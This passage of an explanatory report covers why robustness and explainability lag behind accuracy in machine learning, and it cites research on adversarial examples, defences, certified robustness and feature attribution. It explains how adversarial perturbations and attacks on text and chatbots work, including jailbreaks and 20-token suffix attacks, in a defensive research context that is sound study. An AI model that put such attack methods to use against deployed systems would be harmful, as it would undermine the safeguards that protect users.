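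Musser and colleagues report that companies rarely tell their users or other companies when they find weaknesses or observe attacks. Some may prefer not to look, because news of an AI vulnerability attracts so much attention. One workshop participant also estimated that adding a machine learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. Many software libraries make this worse with default settings that favour speed and slight performance gains over security.

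Commercial incentives also extend well beyond companies' own products. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with a corporate author or corporate funding rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019.

The evidence about public funders is more mixed. Their need for accountability produced the common task method, and a rising score is still easy to defend to a finance ministry. But the statement by Musser and colleagues is about government researchers, not the agencies that award grants, and those agencies can also pay for work that the market neglects. DARPA itself funded the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which produced a testbed, software tools and a benchmark dataset for attacks and defences. Musser and colleagues recommend more such spending because industry may underinvest in security. They also want governments to treat AI security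 as part of basic AI research.

### What developers publish about their models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows the same preference in what companies publish about their most advanced models. It compared seven well-known models on nine benchmarks of general capability, such as science questions, mathematics and programming, and nine benchmarks of responsible AI.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
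|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and 5 of 63 responsible AI results. The previous two editions of the index found a similar gap.

Stanford HAI warns that the empty cells don't necessarily mean companies ignore these risks. Developers run their own evaluations, ask testers to attack their models, and check whether the models behave as intended. But they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare across companies. The table therefore shows how much companies publish in comparable form rather than how much work they do on these risks.

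The choice of benchmarks also limits what the comparison can show about the maturity gap. Stanford HAI classifies four of the nine responsible AI benchmarks as security benchmarks, while others cover fairness, factual accuracy and the manipulation of people. None tests explainability. Stanford HAI says the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability does not exist, so a developer who wanted to report a comparable score would have had no obvious benchmark to use.

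Independent evaluators do not fill the gap. Stanford HAI found that public benchmarking platforms concentrate overwhelmingly on reasoning, programming, mathematics and the handling of images and other media. It says this is partly because some properties depend heavily on context, so a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. That explanation is weaker for resistance to jailbreaks, which testers can measure in much the same way for any chatbot.

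The models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released successors. The comparison is good evidence of how companies reported results at the end of that year, but it can't show whether the documents for models released in late 2026 are any better.

### Did accuracy have to come first?

One defence of this history is that researchers worked in a sensible order, because nobody needs to secure or explain a model that doesn't work. This is persuasive for the early years. In 2010 the winning ImageNet model missed more than a quarter of the images even with five guesses at each, so there was little point in studying whether a specially designed sticker could make it worse. The surge in robustness papers that Toner and Acharya found also fits this account, because it came soon after deep networks had begun to work well.

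However, if researchers had only been waiting for accurate models, the emphasis on performance should have weakened once they had them. Models now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a classic benchmark of handwritten digits, and ImageNet error was below 4% by 2015. Yet responsible AI's share of papers at the general conferences has stayed roughly flat since 2019. Birhane and colleagues' rough automatic count of NeurIPS papers back to 1987 also suggested that appeals to performance had gradually become more common. They advise caution because the count included papers much older than those they trained their classifiers on.

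Leaving security until later also makes flaws harder to fix. Musser and colleagues give the example of image libraries that shrink photographs to a standard size before a model processes them. The default method in most libraries lets an attacker craft an image that misleads the model. Safer methods exist, but a model trained on images prepared in one way can't easily switch to another without substantial retraining. Decisions about where training data comes from, or which existing model to build on, are also hard to reverse.

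The "accuracy first" argument therefore explains well why the gap opened, but it doesn't explain well why the gap has lasted. It also works better for robustness than for explainability. Engineers can add some defences to a finished network, though with drawbacks, but if they chose a deep network over a readable model because it scored higher, they can't make it readable later by working on explanations.

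### How reliable are the accuracy scores?

Critics of benchmarks point out that accuracy scores are much less trustworthy than they look, in which case robustness, explainability and cybersecurity may not be so far behind.

ImageNet is again the best-studied example. About 20% of its images have more than one plausible label, but the dataset accepts only one. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that the five-guess rule can give odd results. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks. A model that answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the photograph shows a dog in a street with all those things around it.

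There was also reason to fear that years of competition on the same images had adapted models to the test rather than to the task. The textbook rule is to keep test data private, but as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts, machine learning researchers put it on the internet for anyone to use. To check whether models had adapted to the test, one group of researchers collected new images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. But the newer, more accurate models lost less than the older ones, and they would be expected to lose more if years of adapting to the test had caused the drop. The researchers instead attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of images.

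The ranking of the models hardly changed, though. This pattern recurs with other datasets, including ImageNot, which its creators filled with noisy material from the web to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. An accuracy benchmark can therefore show quite reliably which of two models is better, even when its scores are a poor guide to how good either of them is. Rankings are reliable only when the difference between models is large enough. *Position* cites work showing that small changes to a test, or to the random numbers used in training, can shift results by more than the gains that papers report.

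Language models show similar swings in accuracy. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark of 13,000 questions that tests whether models can distinguish what people know from what they believe. When a question attributed a false belief to a third person, newer models answered correctly 95% of the time. When the user stated the false belief in the first person, accuracy fell to 62.6%. Neither figure alone describes these models' accuracy, and a developer who published only the higher one would give a misleading impression.

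These criticisms reduce accuracy's apparent lead, especially for anyone deciding whether a system is good enough to use. A researcher can make do with a ranking, but a hospital needs to know how many patients a model will misdiagnose. Even so, much of what the critics have found is a lack of robustness. Distribution shift explains why accuracy scores fall when the photographs come from a slightly different source, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite small image corruptions as another cause of sharp drops. Better accuracy tests would expose more of the robustness gap without closing it. They would help even less with explainability, for which researchers have not yet agreed on a score.

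## Why is robustness harder to achieve than accuracy?

Robustness is harder to achieve than accuracy because a robust model has to be right about every permitted variation of an input, not just the input itself. This makes training and testing against deliberate attacks much harder. After more than ten years of research, the best defences for image classifiers still fail on a large share of test images. More accurate models do usually cope better with natural changes, though, such as snow on a sign or an ageing lens.

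### Average loss and worst-case loss

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss. The loss L measures how wrong the model is about one example. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Let θ stand for the parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the usual objective and a robust version of it:

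- Ordinary training: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x, y) over the data.
- Robust training: choose θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the data, where the maximum covers every permitted change δ.

The only difference is the "max", which represents an attacker who knows the model and picks the most harmful change for each input. With images, researchers usually let the attacker change every colour value of every pixel slightly, commonly by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

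Training a robust model is harder because the developer must first find the input changes that maximize the model's loss, and these shift whenever the parameters do. Testing is also harder because nobody has a practical way to find the true maximum for a large network. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, which a stronger attack could lower.

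A robustness score, unlike an ordinary accuracy score, can fall when the tester tries harder. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks while classifying images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

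### Why ordinary tests miss the weakness

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, one of the simplest kinds, to show how tiny changes can add up. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the products to get a score. Suppose a positive score means a stop sign and a negative score means some other sign. The input has 10,000 features, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01.

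- Random changes: each product moves by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, up or down with equal probability. Most of the movements cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01.
- Chosen changes: the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. All the products now move in the same direction, and the score falls by 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.0.

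An image with a score of 0.5 keeps its label under practically any random change, but a chosen change lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label. A tester could add random noise to the image a million times without seeing a failure. Ordinary test images don't expose the weakness any better, because nobody selected them to cause failures. The problem also grows with the size of the input, since the effect of a chosen change on the score grows with the number of features, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number.

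Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They then created adversarial examples by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction that most increased the model's error. The error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits. They also trained a neural network on images with random noise, but it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise.

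Simple statistical models therefore have adversarial examples too, and are not automatically safer than deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues even argued that deep networks have an advantage, because they can at least represent functions that resist small changes, while linear models cannot. They also thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but that explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above explains how small changes accumulate, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

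### Training on attacks

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training:

1. The program takes a batch of training images and gives each one a small random change.
2. It calculates which direction of change in each pixel would increase the loss, takes a small step that way, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It repeats this, often ten times.
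3. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. It moves on to the next batch and attacks the updated model from scratch.

Training against a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per round, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network also has to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn to recognize ordinary digits produced the same answer for every image when trained against strong attacks. Weaker attacks require less computation, but training on them can fail to make a network robust. When the permitted changes to the images were large, networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to longer ones.

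Even when adversarial training works, it offers no guarantee. It produces a model that withstood the attacks somebody tried.

### Certified defences and exact checks

A certified defence proves that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's answer. One such method, randomised smoothing, makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. A small change to the original image hardly alters the noisy copies as a whole, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

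*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives the size of change that the vote can withstand as σ/2 × (z₁ − z₂). Here σ is the strength of the noise, and z₁ and z₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.125, and the vote splits 90% to 10%. Then z₁ is 1.28, z₂ is −1.28, and the guarantee covers changes of size 0.16. This is a total for the whole image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if an attacker spread the change evenly, the guarantee would cover a change to each value of only about 0.3% of its range.

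The guarantee holds only with high probability because the votes are a random sample. The main drawback is that every input requires several thousand predictions. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that researchers typically evaluate such methods on 1% of ImageNet's validation images to save time.

Lipschitz networks do not need the voting. They are designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does, so a label is safe whenever its score leads the others by a large enough margin. This guarantee is certain and requires no extra computation at prediction time. But Prach and Lampert report that robust networks still perform far worse than one might hope, even on fairly simple datasets and when only very small changes to the input are allowed.

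Exact verification goes further by either proving that an input is safe or finding a change to it that makes the network fail. For deep networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Mangal and colleagues report that existing exact methods scale poorly to networks of modern size.

A small decision tree is much easier to verify. Suppose one of its rules tests whether the share of red in a sign exceeds 0.30. If a sign has a share of 0.35 and the permitted change is 0.02, the share must stay between 0.33 and 0.37, so the checker can ignore every branch for signs at or below 0.30. For each leaf, the checker determines whether a permitted change could reach it and, if so, whether its label is wrong. A tree with 50 leaves needs at most 50 such checks, and the answer is exact. The advantage shrinks when engineers combine many trees, because the checker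 must then consider combinations of leaves. The guarantee also covers only the prepared features, and a sticker could easily change the share of red by more than 0.02.

Mangal and colleagues observe that certified defences have not caught on and that practitioners are willing to deploy models that remain open to adversarial examples. Robust models are therefore scarce partly because developers don't use the methods that exist, as well as because those methods are limited.

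### Broken defences and current scores

Guarantees of robustness are appealing because many defences without them have failed. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that other researchers had already shown many of the proposed training methods to be ineffective. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that most published defences had been shown to be ineffective, and that adversarial training, the simplest defence, was the most effective of the rest.

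Many defences had looked good because the tests were weak. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier can label identical grey squares correctly 70% of the time, so the attack in that test must have been far weaker than the worst case.

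Researchers responded by agreeing on a stronger shared test. AutoAttack combines four different attacks and needs no tuning, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank defended models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained models on that leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust model on each benchmark still falls well short of the best ordinary accuracy:

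| Benchmark and permitted change | Best ordinary model: accuracy | Most robust model: accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by up to 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of up to 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each value by up to 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

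Without a defence, robust accuracy is often zero. Salvatore and colleagues include a standard network with an accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0%. The figure of 75.3% is a large improvement on that, and on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show any progress since then.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and "boundary error", the share of cases that a model gets right until somebody alters them. In the table's first row, the robust error of 24.7% consists of 6.4 points of ordinary error and 18.3 points of boundary error. About three quarters of the failures are therefore on photographs that the model classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

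The gap between 75% and 100% nevertheless overstates the shortfall. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that defeated their best model and showed them to three people and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. They estimated that an average person would score about 90% on the full altered test set. All three people belonged to the research team, so this figure is rough, but it suggests a shortfall of about 15 points instead of 25. Closing that gap by scaling alone would be impractical. They estimated that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to reach human performance, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time.

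The scores also make the models look more robust than they are. Mangal and colleagues discuss the objection that a limit on pixel changes is both too strict and too generous. Real attackers don't respect the limit, but they also rarely control every pixel. A sticker on a road marking, for example, changes a few pixels by more than the benchmarks allow. Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within this limit as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A score of 75% is therefore useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't predict how often a car would misread a sign someone had tampered with.

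### How much more data does robustness need?

One explanation for the slow progress is that robust models need more training examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple artificial problem. Each example has d features and belongs to one of two classes, which form overlapping clouds of points around opposite centres. The clouds overlap little enough that a learner can reach 99% accuracy from a single example. To be as accurate when an attacker can change each feature by a small fixed amount, the learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. With 10,000 features, that is on the order of a hundred times as many, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

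No learning algorithm can get around this lower limit. Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where robustness carried over to new images less well than accuracy did. After adversarial training, their network could label almost all its training images correctly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one.

Prach and Lampert constructed a more extreme case. In their family of problems, a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. One tiny feature always reveals the label. The other, larger features also determine it, but through an arbitrary rule that a learner can only memorise case by case. An ordinary learner uses the tiny feature and classifies every example correctly. But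 an attacker can erase that feature with a minute change, and the learner then does hardly better than guessing unless it has seen an enormous number of examples.

Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, although the need for data should be less drastic with real photographs because they don't follow arbitrary rules. Developers of the strongest models already train on extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a record-setting CIFAR-10 model on 300 million computer-generated images, while the original training set has only 50,000.

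### Must robustness cost accuracy?

More data wouldn't help if accuracy and robustness were incompatible, and Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial problem to prove that they can be. In this problem, one strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it.

In a simple example, a model can use one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature leans toward the correct answer by 0.03 but has independent random noise of size 1, so it is nearly useless alone. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so their average gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time, and a model trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker can reverse the lean by shifting every weak feature by 0.06, a small fraction of its normal noise, which makes the model wrong about 99.9% of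 the time. The strong feature is much harder to fake, but a model that relies on it alone can never exceed 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues calculated the limit for every compromise between these extremes. In this problem, a model with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%. The two can be equal only at 95%. Unlimited training data would not change these limits, because they follow from the problem itself.

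Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in real image collections are well separated. For each image, they searched for the most similar image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack may change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the closest pair of training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one value, about seven times as much. Three other collections also had wide gaps once the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images. They also proved that whenever the classes are more than twice the attack size apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

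That proof shows that a good classifier exists but doesn't show that anyone can train it. In the problem Prach and Lampert studied, a perfect classifier also exists, yet no method can learn it from a realistic amount of data. Yang and colleagues also measured distances only within the available images, and they acknowledge that a larger collection might contain closer pairs. Still, people recognise objects accurately and such small changes hardly ever fool them, so a fundamental conflict between accuracy and robustness seems unlikely for ordinary photographs.

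With present methods, however, defending a model against attack usually makes it less accurate. Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points of accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Only two defended models beat their counterparts, both by less than half a point. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, but the exact matches alone gave losses of 4 to 14 points. Adversarial training can improve accuracy when training data is scarce, as Tsipras and colleagues found with handwritten digits, but the benefit disappears as the amount of data grows.

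Yang and colleagues blamed the training process. Researchers had invented new loss functions for robustness, but still used network designs and optimisation methods refined for accuracy. This supports the Joint Research Centre's view that research priorities helped to create the gap. The results on data suggest that different priorities would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer explanation, based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They estimated the number of independent directions in which such a set extends. Photographs of a real object, such as cats, extend in about 10 to 20 directions, but the images that a standard network confidently classifies as cats extend in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Nearly every image is therefore close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat, even if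 people would see only noise. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the best network's sets extended in about 250 directions. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that shrinking the sets directly would make a network robust.

### Natural changes

Distribution shift has no attacker, so the objective no longer includes the "max". The developer wants a low average loss on the data the model will receive in use, which is hard because she doesn't have that data yet. Once she has photographs from snowy roads, for example, she can measure accuracy on them in the usual way.

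Natural changes usually do less damage than attacks but more than random noise. In the linear example, if an ageing lens shifts 60% of the features in the harmful direction and 40% in the helpful one, the score moves by 0.2, compared with 0.01 for random changes and 1.0 for an attack. An unlucky shift can be much worse. The proof by Schmidt and colleagues needs only one fixed change for each class, so it also covers shifts that nobody designed to fool a particular model.

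Accuracy and robustness to natural changes often improve together, as in the retest of ImageNet models on new photographs, where the more accurate models lost less accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a similar pattern for model size. The average failure rate across tests that included random noise, masks, corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of objects fell from nearly 50% for small models to below 15% for the largest. It fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, so each further improvement needs a much larger model. Because the average combines natural and artificial changes, it is only indirect evidence about natural ones such as snow or ageing cameras.

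Under deliberate attack, however, more accurate models can be less robust. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* cites a comparison of 18 network designs from the ImageNet contest, in which the more accurate designs were more vulnerable to adversarial examples. A high accuracy score can give a buyer some reassurance about how a model will perform in bad weather, but not about how well it will resist attacks.

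Even a model that handles today's changes well needs maintenance. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) points out that accuracy can decline as the world changes and no longer matches the training data. Developers can retrain the model on recent data, but they may introduce new faults if they don't test the new version thoroughly.

### Does scale make language models robust?

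Evidence from images suggests that larger models may remain vulnerable to attacks, even if they handle natural changes better. Salvatore and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP, a model trained on a massive collection of images and text, as in small classifiers. The set of images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" was about as vast as the set it matched to a string of random letters.

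Results for language models are more mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models resist some attacks better, but the gains vary with the type of attack. It also cites earlier work in which size alone didn't consistently improve robustness, while attackers who used more computing power did reliably better. A larger model may therefore make an attack harder without preventing it.

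Scale seems to help most when developers also train for robustness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing power adversarial training needed to defend language models that classify text, for example as spam. The target was to cut a strong automated attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping accuracy within two points of its starting value. Larger models needed less computing power to reach this target, relative to what their original training had used. But no model of any size reached it when the adversarial training used a weaker attack.

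Developers can also let a model do more computation before it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take both images and text, using altered images as the attack. The extra computation added little robustness unless training had already made the model robust enough for the attack. Light adversarial training was sufficient when the changes to the images were small.

### What counts as a small change to a text?

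Limiting how much each pixel can change preserves an image's meaning in nearly all cases, but text has no comparable limit. Adding "not" to "the patient should take the tablets" reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase may change every word and preserve it. A rule that counts altered words would therefore treat the reversal as a smaller change than the paraphrase. A better rule would permit every change that preserves the meaning, but Mangal and colleagues argue that similarity of meaning cannot be formalised. Without a definition of the permitted changes, researchers cannot specify the "max" in the robust objective or certify a model against it.

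Testers can restrict the attacker in other ways, such as by allowing only 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) at the end of a message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that still leaves about 10⁹⁴ possible endings. The attacker also can't change a word by a fraction, as is possible with a pixel, so the step-by-step search that works on images has to be modified for text.

Robustness is also harder to measure when a model's output is open-ended. A spam filter gives one of two answers, so a tester can count the wrong ones. A chatbot can answer a question well in countless ways, and it can fail by being false, harmful or merely unhelpful. Somebody has to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded, and two judges may disagree about a reply that refuses at first and then gives half the information. A chatbot's robustness score therefore depends on the attacks, the effort put into them and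 the judge, and two scores are comparable only if all three were the same.

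## Why is it hard to tell whether an explanation is right?

An explanation of a model's output is hard to check because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with. To score an explanation the way they score accuracy, testers would already have to know why the model gave that output, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation.

If the traffic-sign classifier relied on the motorway barrier behind a speed-limit sign, an incorrect post-hoc explanation that highlighted the numerals would look more convincing than a correct one that highlighted the barrier. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, and faithful if it accurately represents what the model does.

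How plausible an explanation looks to people can be unrelated to how faithfully it reflects what the model did. *ICE* (2026) compared the two for three language models whose explanations consisted of highlighted words. The highlighting's agreement with people's own choices had almost no correlation with its faithfulness (below 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). On that task, at least, asking people to judge the explanations would have been almost no help in finding out which ones were faithful.

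Faithfulness alone isn't enough either. A printout of every calculation in a deep network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it.

### Models that people can read

Traditional machine learning can avoid this problem because people can read a small enough model directly, without a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use such models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. She reports that simple models often perform about as well as deep networks on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure).

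Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A three-rule model that considers only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

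Being able to read a model can help researchers make it more accurate. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data.

Simple models can do this well because on many datasets, many different models reach nearly the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that where this effect is large, simple and accurate models tend to exist. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the same claim for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. For example, whether someone is arrested again depends partly on chance, which even a more complicated model can't predict.

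Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate readable curve for each feature. It scored 0.8430 at detecting heart disease from survey answers, while four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that a large pretrained model redesigned to be easier to inspect averaged 82.87% accuracy on 55 other tabular datasets, compared with 83.33% for the best version of the original.

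There are clear exceptions, though. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven tabular datasets by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782, a decision tree 0.787 and XGBoost, a large combination of trees, 0.815. On another, the same three models scored 0.224, 0.448 and 0.638. A more elaborate interpretable model scored 0.634 on the second dataset, but it is a neural network that learns its own features, so someone first has to work out what they mean.

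Researchers can't always know in advance which readable model will do well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. The characteristics of the data predicted how the methods ranked when the task was to predict a number, but not when it was classification. For tabular data, it therefore makes sense to try a readable model first and see what a complex one adds.

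Images and text are harder because they have no columns with a clear meaning. A single pixel's brightness means nothing, so a short rule about pixels wouldn't help. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. But she thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

Language models still lose a lot of performance when they are built to be easier to explain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models whose developers forced most of the connection weights to be zero during training. Researchers can trace the computations in these models more easily, but the models perform worse. They would have to be much larger to match an ordinary model, which is currently impractical.

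### Dividing the credit between features

The most common post-hoc methods for deep networks are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, these numbers form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most.

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was first a way to share a cost fairly among several people. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out how to apply it to a model. One version works like this:

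1. Choose a baseline, an input in which every feature counts as absent.
2. Switch the features to their real values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average the changes that belong to each feature.

As a formula, the credit for feature i is the sum, over every set S of the other features, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

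Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, there are more than half a million possible sets S for each feature, so software usually uses a sample of them.

Suppose a very simple classifier checks whether a sign is red (1 for yes, 0 for no) and whether it has eight corners, and multiplies the two answers. An output of 1 means "stop". The sign ahead is red and has eight corners, so the output is 1. How much of that is due to each feature depends on the baseline:

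| Baseline | Switching red first | Switching corners first | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0): not red, not eight corners | Red adds 0, corners add 1 | Corners add 0, red adds 1 | Red ½, corners ½ |
| (0,1): not red, eight corners | Red adds 1, corners add 0 | Corners add 0, red adds 1 | Red 1, corners 0 |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the first compares the stop sign with a sign that has neither feature, and the second compares it with an eight-cornered sign of another colour. Someone who saw only "red: 100%" might conclude that the corners don't matter, although the classifier would never output "stop" without them.

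Choosing a baseline for real data is difficult. It's not obvious, for example, what a neutral age or blood pressure would be. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that using zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attributions.

The Shapley value's reputation rests on a proof that no other method satisfies a short list of reasonable rules. One rule is that the credits must add up to the total change in output, and another is that an unused feature gets no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that this proof does not lead to a single explanation, because v(S) can be defined in several ways. One popular definition has no fixed baseline. To work out what a patient's blood test contributes, it averages the model's output over people in the data with the same test result. Those people may also tend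 to have similar body weights, which can change the average and give the blood test credit even if the model never uses it.

Sundararajan and Najmi tried this version on a model that predicts how diabetes progresses. The model did not use seven of its ten features, but the method gave all seven some credit. A bank that used the method to check that its loan model does not use a forbidden feature could reach the wrong conclusion.

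Rudin describes a similar mistake in the debate over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of the tool, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a tool that doesn't use it. This shows that a post-hoc model can predict outputs well and still explain them incorrectly, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

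*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods can fail for reasons other than a poor choice of baseline. The result covers methods, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose credits add up to the total change in the model's output and combine in a simple way when models are added together. For models as flexible as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a model relies on a misleading feature. The theorem does not show how often this happens in practice.

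Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to learn whether the barrier affects the traffic-sign classifier, an engineer could edit the barrier out of 200 photographs and count how many labels change.

### Tests without an answer key

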